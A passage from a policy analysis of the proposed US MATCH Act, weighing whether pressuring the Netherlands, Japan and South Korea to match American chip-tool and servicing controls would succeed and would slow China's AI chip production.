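On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this arrangement on 31 December. It said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. After talks with the companies and the South Korean government, it approved their tool shipments for 2026. The plants kept running, but the companies now depend on a decision that BIS can change every year. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes roughly 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, so a refusal would seriously harm both companies.

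The MATCH Act would add little to US leverage over South Korea. Its countrywide controls exclude existing plants in China as long as companies based outside the countries of concern own and operate them. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian would qualify, but new plants and plants sold to Chinese companies would not. The excluded plants would still need the yearly approvals, so BIS can already put pressure on South Korea without a new law or a tariff. However, BIS presented the 2025 change as closing a loophole, not as a penalty for backfill.

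### The argument for compelling allies

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports the MATCH Act as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. The argument for using a threat to do this has three premises:

1. Talks have stalled, so allies will not close the gap voluntarily.
2. The United States can credibly threaten to control their companies' sales itself.
3. Allied governments will respond to that threat by adopting the controls, not by resisting.

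### Have talks stalled?

Allied engineers still service tools in advanced Chinese plants four years after American engineers had to leave, which is good evidence that diplomacy has not closed the gap between US and allied controls. But the Dutch government tightened its controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so there has been slow progress without a law like the MATCH Act.

American policy has also made the request harder to accept. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI processors to Chinese customers case by case. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to الاقتصادية. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up selling machines to China while an American company sells chips there. The defense package would partly address this objection by banning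 sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

Washington has also made little public effort to offer allies something in return, such as compensation for lost sales or help against Chinese retaliation. The Senate bill describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the best path to alignment. The talks so far have not been enough, but this does not show that a better offer would fail.

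### Is the threat credible?

The legal part of the threat is credible because BIS would only have to remove the Dutch and Japanese exemptions. A statute would also make it harder for the president to trade the controls away in negotiations with China.

But presidents do not always enforce statutory deadlines. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the delay until a deal closed a year later. He could do the same with the MATCH Act, particularly if China threatened American industry over it. The Dutch might also doubt that the United States would go much beyond fines, because American chipmakers need ASML.

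I think the threat is more credible with the law, mainly because ASML and Tokyo Electron could not safely assume that BIS would leave them alone.

### Would allies comply?

In 1982 America's European allies refused to comply with a similar demand. To punish the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland, President Reagan in June barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Britain ordered companies not to comply, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. In September a court in The Hague ruled that the American order did not excuse Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another American company, from fulfilling a contract. Reagan cut several European companies off from American technology but withdrew the restrictions in November,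 after the allies agreed to study tighter controls on trade with the Soviet Union.

The pipeline dispute resembles the current one. Europeans complained that Reagan was asking them to make a sacrifice he had spared American farmers, because he had resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. But the European companies already had much of the American technology they needed for the pipeline, whereas ASML needs a continuous supply of American parts. A Dutch order to defy the United States could put that supply at risk.

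The return of US sanctions on Iran in 2018 is a closer guide to how companies would behave. The EU used its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but Total, Maersk and many others left Iran anyway because they could not risk their American business. ASML would probably make the same choice. The Dutch government would then have to either leave the decisions to BIS or adopt controls of its own, as it did in 2024.

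The Dutch and Japanese governments could legally comply, at least on sales. The 2023 controls and the laws behind them contradict CSIS's claim that they could not. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security. Japan's foreign trade law allows controls on exports that could threaten international peace and security. Servicing is harder, because the EU's rules on technical assistance mainly concern weapons and military uses. A Dutch licence requirement for repairing scanners in commercial plants might need new legislation, which would be difficult to pass in 150 days.

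China could also harm allies that complied, as the Netherlands found in the Nexperia affair. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of basic chips, many of them for cars, and its Chinese parent, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. However, court documents later showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

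China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages or cut production. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October, the United States suspended its ownership rule, which had helped start the crisis, for a year, and China began to allow exports again. The Dutch suspended their own order on 19 November, but European manufacturers were left with a damaged supply chain.

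Taking control of a Chinese-owned company is more provocative than refusing a licence for a scanner, so China may respond less harshly to tighter tool controls than it did over Nexperia. The Nexperia case still gives the Dutch a good reason to want a promise of American support before they act, and the published versions of the MATCH Act contain none.

Even if allies adopt matching controls under US pressure, they might enforce them poorly. BIS has few officers abroad and would need Dutch and Japanese officials to inspect shipments, question engineers and investigate suspicious orders. A government that considered the controls illegitimate could put little effort into this work.

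## Whether matched controls would slow China's chipmaking

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could slow China's chipmaking by adopting the American controls in full, including the restrictions on parts and servicing. This would work if China's advanced plants still depend on allied tools, if those tools would deteriorate without their makers' help, and if having fewer working tools would reduce the output of AI chips. The evidence is strong for the first condition but weaker for the other two, partly because a shortage of memory now limits Chinese AI chip production more than a shortage of lithography machines does.

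### China's dependence on allied tools

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which supports the MATCH Act, reported in April 2026 that China had spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Many of these machines went to plants making older chips, and some buyers were stockpiling, so the figures overstate what advanced plants need in a normal year.

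ASML had nearly 1,400 machines of all kinds in China by November 2023, its head of China told TMTPost (2023). Liang and Hsiao note in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China* that most of them may not make advanced chips. China has far fewer immersion machines, which matter most. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives about 180 DUV imports between 2021 and 2024, while the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which argues for restrictions on servicing, puts China's immersion fleet at several hundred. The figure of 180 probably covers only immersion machines, because ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all types worldwide in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and a 70% share would give China about 260 in that year alone.

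Chinese companies supply only about 1% of the lithography equipment the country needs, according to CSIS. Every advanced AI chip made in China therefore depends on imported immersion machines, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* also says.

The ban on EUV machines is the best evidence that a control can work when every supplier complies. SMIC has sold "7-nanometre" chips, made with immersion machines, since 2022. (The numbers name generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip.) TSMC reached that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, while the House committee found that China still could not make 5-nanometre chips at scale. But EUV machines were unusually easy to control because they had a single supplier and China did not already have any. China already has many immersion machines, and several countries make etching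 tools.

### Chinese replacements

Chinese toolmakers have made much more progress in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography. ChinaTalk judges that their etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, but that they might be slower and that China could not quickly build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's machines. The House committee is more cautious, saying that tools from Naura and AMEC are moving onto advanced production lines but that Chinese suppliers still lag in most of the categories needed for the best chips.

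In lithography, the state-backed company SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei, has moved faster, and SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine in 2025. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines in quantity. Its first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The company aims to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that ASML sold China roughly 90 better machines in 2024.

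Building a machine is also easier than using it to make advanced chips reliably. The AI Futures Project tried to forecast when Chinese immersion machines would support 7-nanometre production on a large commercial scale, using ASML's history in two ways:

- **By industry.** The first DUV research tool appeared in 1988, 30 years before TSMC's commercial 7-nanometre production. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Starting instead from each company's first DUV product gives a gap of 27 years and a date of 2038.
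- **By product.** Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007, which were 8 to 11 years from the same milestone. That gives 2033 to 2036.

The same approach gives 2037 to 2044 for EUV. These forecasts rest on the history of one company, ASML, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. China knows which designs worked, has hired former ASML staff and stolen trade secrets, and can take imported machines apart. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up some of the research, but could not estimate by how much. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. The mass production reported in July doesn't settle the timing, because the forecast had already allowed for Yuliangsheng's plan to start in 2027.

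Matched controls could delay these machines too. Some of their critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have already held back production this year. A Japanese ban on parts for Chinese toolmakers might therefore do more to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers than a ban on finished machines would.

### What would happen if servicing stopped

ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers full-time at Chinese plants to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts, including the lasers in lithography machines. Immersion machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on the restricted machines but not to make upgrades that improve their performance much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's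 older DUV tools*.

ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all these tools would stop working within a year if servicing ended. A Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times expects a slower "chronic death", with severe damage in the near term.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese plants would stop if ASML left. Most of the engineers who service ASML's machines there are Chinese and were hired in China, and many work for Chinese subcontractors. The plants could hire them, probably at higher pay. Parts are harder to replace, but Beijing RSLaser could offer substitute lasers, and unofficial suppliers already sell copies of other parts. The House committee wants to end servicing, but it cites a Financial Times report that Chinese plants have used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production.

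When American engineers left China's advanced chip plants in 2022, they left behind many American etching, deposition and inspection tools. The plants kept those tools running or replaced them, and SMIC expanded its advanced production over the next four years. This is some evidence that matched controls might not slow China's chipmaking much. However, the plants could buy Japanese replacements, which matched controls would prevent. Lithography machines are also harder to maintain than most etching tools.

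A plant that has not yet started production is more vulnerable to controls than one already running. The United States put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, as it was preparing for mass production. American engineers left, its Taiwanese partner UMC withdrew, and the project stalled. Jinhua has since recovered enough that Epoch AI, a research group, includes it among the companies likely to make meaningful amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2030.

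Poorer maintenance would probably reduce output long before machines stopped altogether. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine runs 90% of the time with ASML's help and 70% without it, and that poorer calibration cuts the share of working chips from 50% to 40%. The plant would then get 38% fewer working chips from that machine. Output of advanced chips would fall first, because making them involves printing a layer several times, and each pattern must line up very precisely with the last.

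Plants could also take parts from some machines to repair others, though this would leave fewer working machines. A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a general shutdown within a year. The decline would be steeper if Japan and the Netherlands stopped supplying lasers and optics as well as engineers. No one has tested this on lithography machines. The Dutch government considered letting ASML's servicing licences lapse in 2024, which Evertiq said could severely disrupt SMIC's advanced production, but servicing continued.

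### From machines to AI chips

Estimates of China's AI chip production start from different bottlenecks. Epoch AI calculates how many chips the available memory could support, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* starts from SMIC's capacity to make processors. In the table below, dies are the individual pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip.

| Source | Position on controls | Method | Estimate |
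|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | Committee supports the MATCH Act | Not given | At most 200,000 advanced Huawei chips in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Credits controls with slowing Huawei; recommends no bill in its analysis | Adds up each source of memory and divides by the memory in each chip | 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis | Commercial research firm | Forecasts SMIC's capacity and yield | Tens of millions of Huawei AI dies a year if they took all the capacity |
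| American Enterprise Institute | Wants a countrywide ban on advanced lithography tools and limits on servicing | Multiplies the machines bought in 2024 by their speed | Enough capacity for several million 7-nanometre wafers a year |

The two figures for 2025 may differ because officials counted only what China could make itself. Huawei's chips that year relied heavily on processor dies obtained from TSMC through a front company and on stockpiled Korean memory.

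Yield, the share of dies that work, is also hard to compare between estimates. The American Enterprise Institute says yields on SMIC's 5-nanometre process may be as low as 20%, with costs 40–50% above TSMC's. But yield falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on an AI die of 800 square millimetres.

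The American Enterprise Institute's calculation is meant to show the danger of selling China more machines, but it also suggests that a ban on new ones would have little immediate effect. China bought roughly 90 immersion machines in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops, so together they could make about 216 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, some of them repeated, for a total of about 110 exposures. Even if immersion machines did all of this work, the 90 machines could print nearly 2 million wafers a year.

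Huawei aims to make 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. About 80 dies the size of its 2025 ones fit on a wafer, and at a 20% yield, 16 of them would work. Huawei would therefore need about 100,000 wafers, a twentieth of what those 90 machines could print in theory. The machines also stop for maintenance and make phone chips and older products, but their capacity would still far exceed what Huawei needs for these processors.

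High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 includes 750,000 that use slower memory, about 510,000 that rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 that use Chinese-made HBM. Together, the chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's own 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's production would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's.

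Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how far Chinese output would fall if allies tightened their controls, though neither Epoch AI nor the American Enterprise Institute calculates this. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Finished chips appear about five months later, so Huawei's 2028 output would use an average of about 60,000 wafers a month. If matched controls froze CXMT at 30,000, Huawei would make about half as many chips that year, equivalent to 500,000 H100s instead of 1 million.

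CXMT could avoid part of that loss by making less ordinary memory. HBM accounts for about 9% of its DRAM wafers in 2026, which implies a total of roughly 330,000 wafers a month. It could make 100,000 HBM wafers a month by devoting 30% of its existing capacity to them, provided it had enough tools to stack the chips. Stacking requires etching deep holes for the connections between layers. Epoch AI finds that controls cover Lam Research's tools for this step but not Tokyo Electron's. Closing this gap could affect China's AI chips sooner than stopping sales of new lithography machines.

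Epoch AI expects the weakness of Huawei's individual chips to matter more by 2028, as memory becomes less scarce. That weakness comes largely from the lack of EUV machines, which allied controls already block. Huawei plans to respond by stacking processor dies, starting with its AI chips in 2030. Much of the equipment for bonding the dies, including machines from the Dutch company Besi and Austria's EV Group, is also outside American controls, so allies could match every current US rule and still supply it.

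Whether this slowdown matters depends on whether the goal is to preserve the American lead or to limit China's own supply. Halving Huawei's 2028 output would lower it from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 0.5%, which would hardly change the American lead. The effect on China's own supply could be much larger by 2030, when Huawei would produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That is more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Tool controls also wouldn't affect China's access to computing power abroad. The House committee cites a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia.

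### Stockpiling before a deadline

China has stockpiled ahead of several rounds of controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* (2026) counts 9 to 11 months between the first American tool controls and the allied ones, during which Chinese plants could keep buying. Chinese companies also acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect. That stock supported much of Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026.

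A 150-day deadline under the MATCH Act would create another such period, though ASML's production capacity would limit purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise capacity by 30% in 2027. At the 2027 rate, it could build about 70 in 150 days, and China would get all of them only if every other customer agreed to wait. The Dutch government could also refuse licences in the meantime.

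Supporters also reply that stockpiled machines, unlike stockpiled memory chips, still need servicing. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), which backs the bill, stresses that China's immersion machines need constant attention from ASML. This argument depends on how well the servicing ban works, since a plant that can maintain its existing machines can probably maintain new ones.

### Pushing China to build its own tools

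CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the restrictions have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified. In December 2025 China began requiring chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese makers. The earlier CSIS analysis of the MATCH Act recommends selling China more technology to keep it dependent and preserve American leverage.

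Supporters can answer that China had this goal long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets from the Made in China 2025 programme, including domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first target while it could still buy ASML's machines, and the new purchasing rule shows that it intends to end its dependence.

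But the controls have given Chinese toolmakers customers, which state money could not easily buy. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine. Toolmakers improve their machines by testing them on real wafers in working plants, and the AI Futures Project notes that sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools rose as plants responded to controls. A complete ban would extend this effect to lithography. The risk is greater in etching and deposition, where Naura and AMEC could take Tokyo Electron's business within a few years, than in lithography, where Chinese toolmakers would have much further to go.

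### Retaliation and lost research money

China has already answered chip controls with restrictions on minerals. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington announced new controls on tools and HBM. In April 2026 it issued regulations on supply-chain security that, according to CSIS, combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one framework. When the MATCH Act moved toward the defense bill in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

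The American Enterprise Institute accepts that China would probably retaliate, but thinks letting it keep buying machines would do more harm. ChinaTalk suggests that a law passed by Congress might provoke less anger than a presidential order, because the president could say he had no choice. That might protect American negotiators, but it would do little for the Netherlands or Japan, whose own governments would be issuing the controls. During the Nexperia dispute, Chinese restrictions quickly affected European carmakers.

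Lost sales could also leave allied toolmakers with less to spend on research. Bank of America estimates that a full ban on immersion machines and related services to China would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%, according to AlgeriaTech. Supporters of matched controls can point to ASML's expansion plans, which suggest that other customers would buy many of the machines China could not. This is a good answer during the AI boom but a weaker one afterward, when Chinese orders might have sustained the company through a slump.

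### The memory shortage

A servicing ban could worsen the worldwide shortage of memory chips, because CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC both rely heavily on ASML's machines. CSIS says memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and warns that a sudden loss of equipment or servicing would raise them further for both data centres and consumer electronics.

Supporters can reply that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are investing heavily in new plants, and that relying on Chinese memory would give Beijing another source of leverage. But new plants take years to build, and poor maintenance could reduce Chinese output within months. The US government could limit the lost output by granting licenses to service machines used for ordinary memory. That restriction would be hard to enforce at CXMT, which can use the same DRAM capacity for phones and computers or for Huawei's AI chips.
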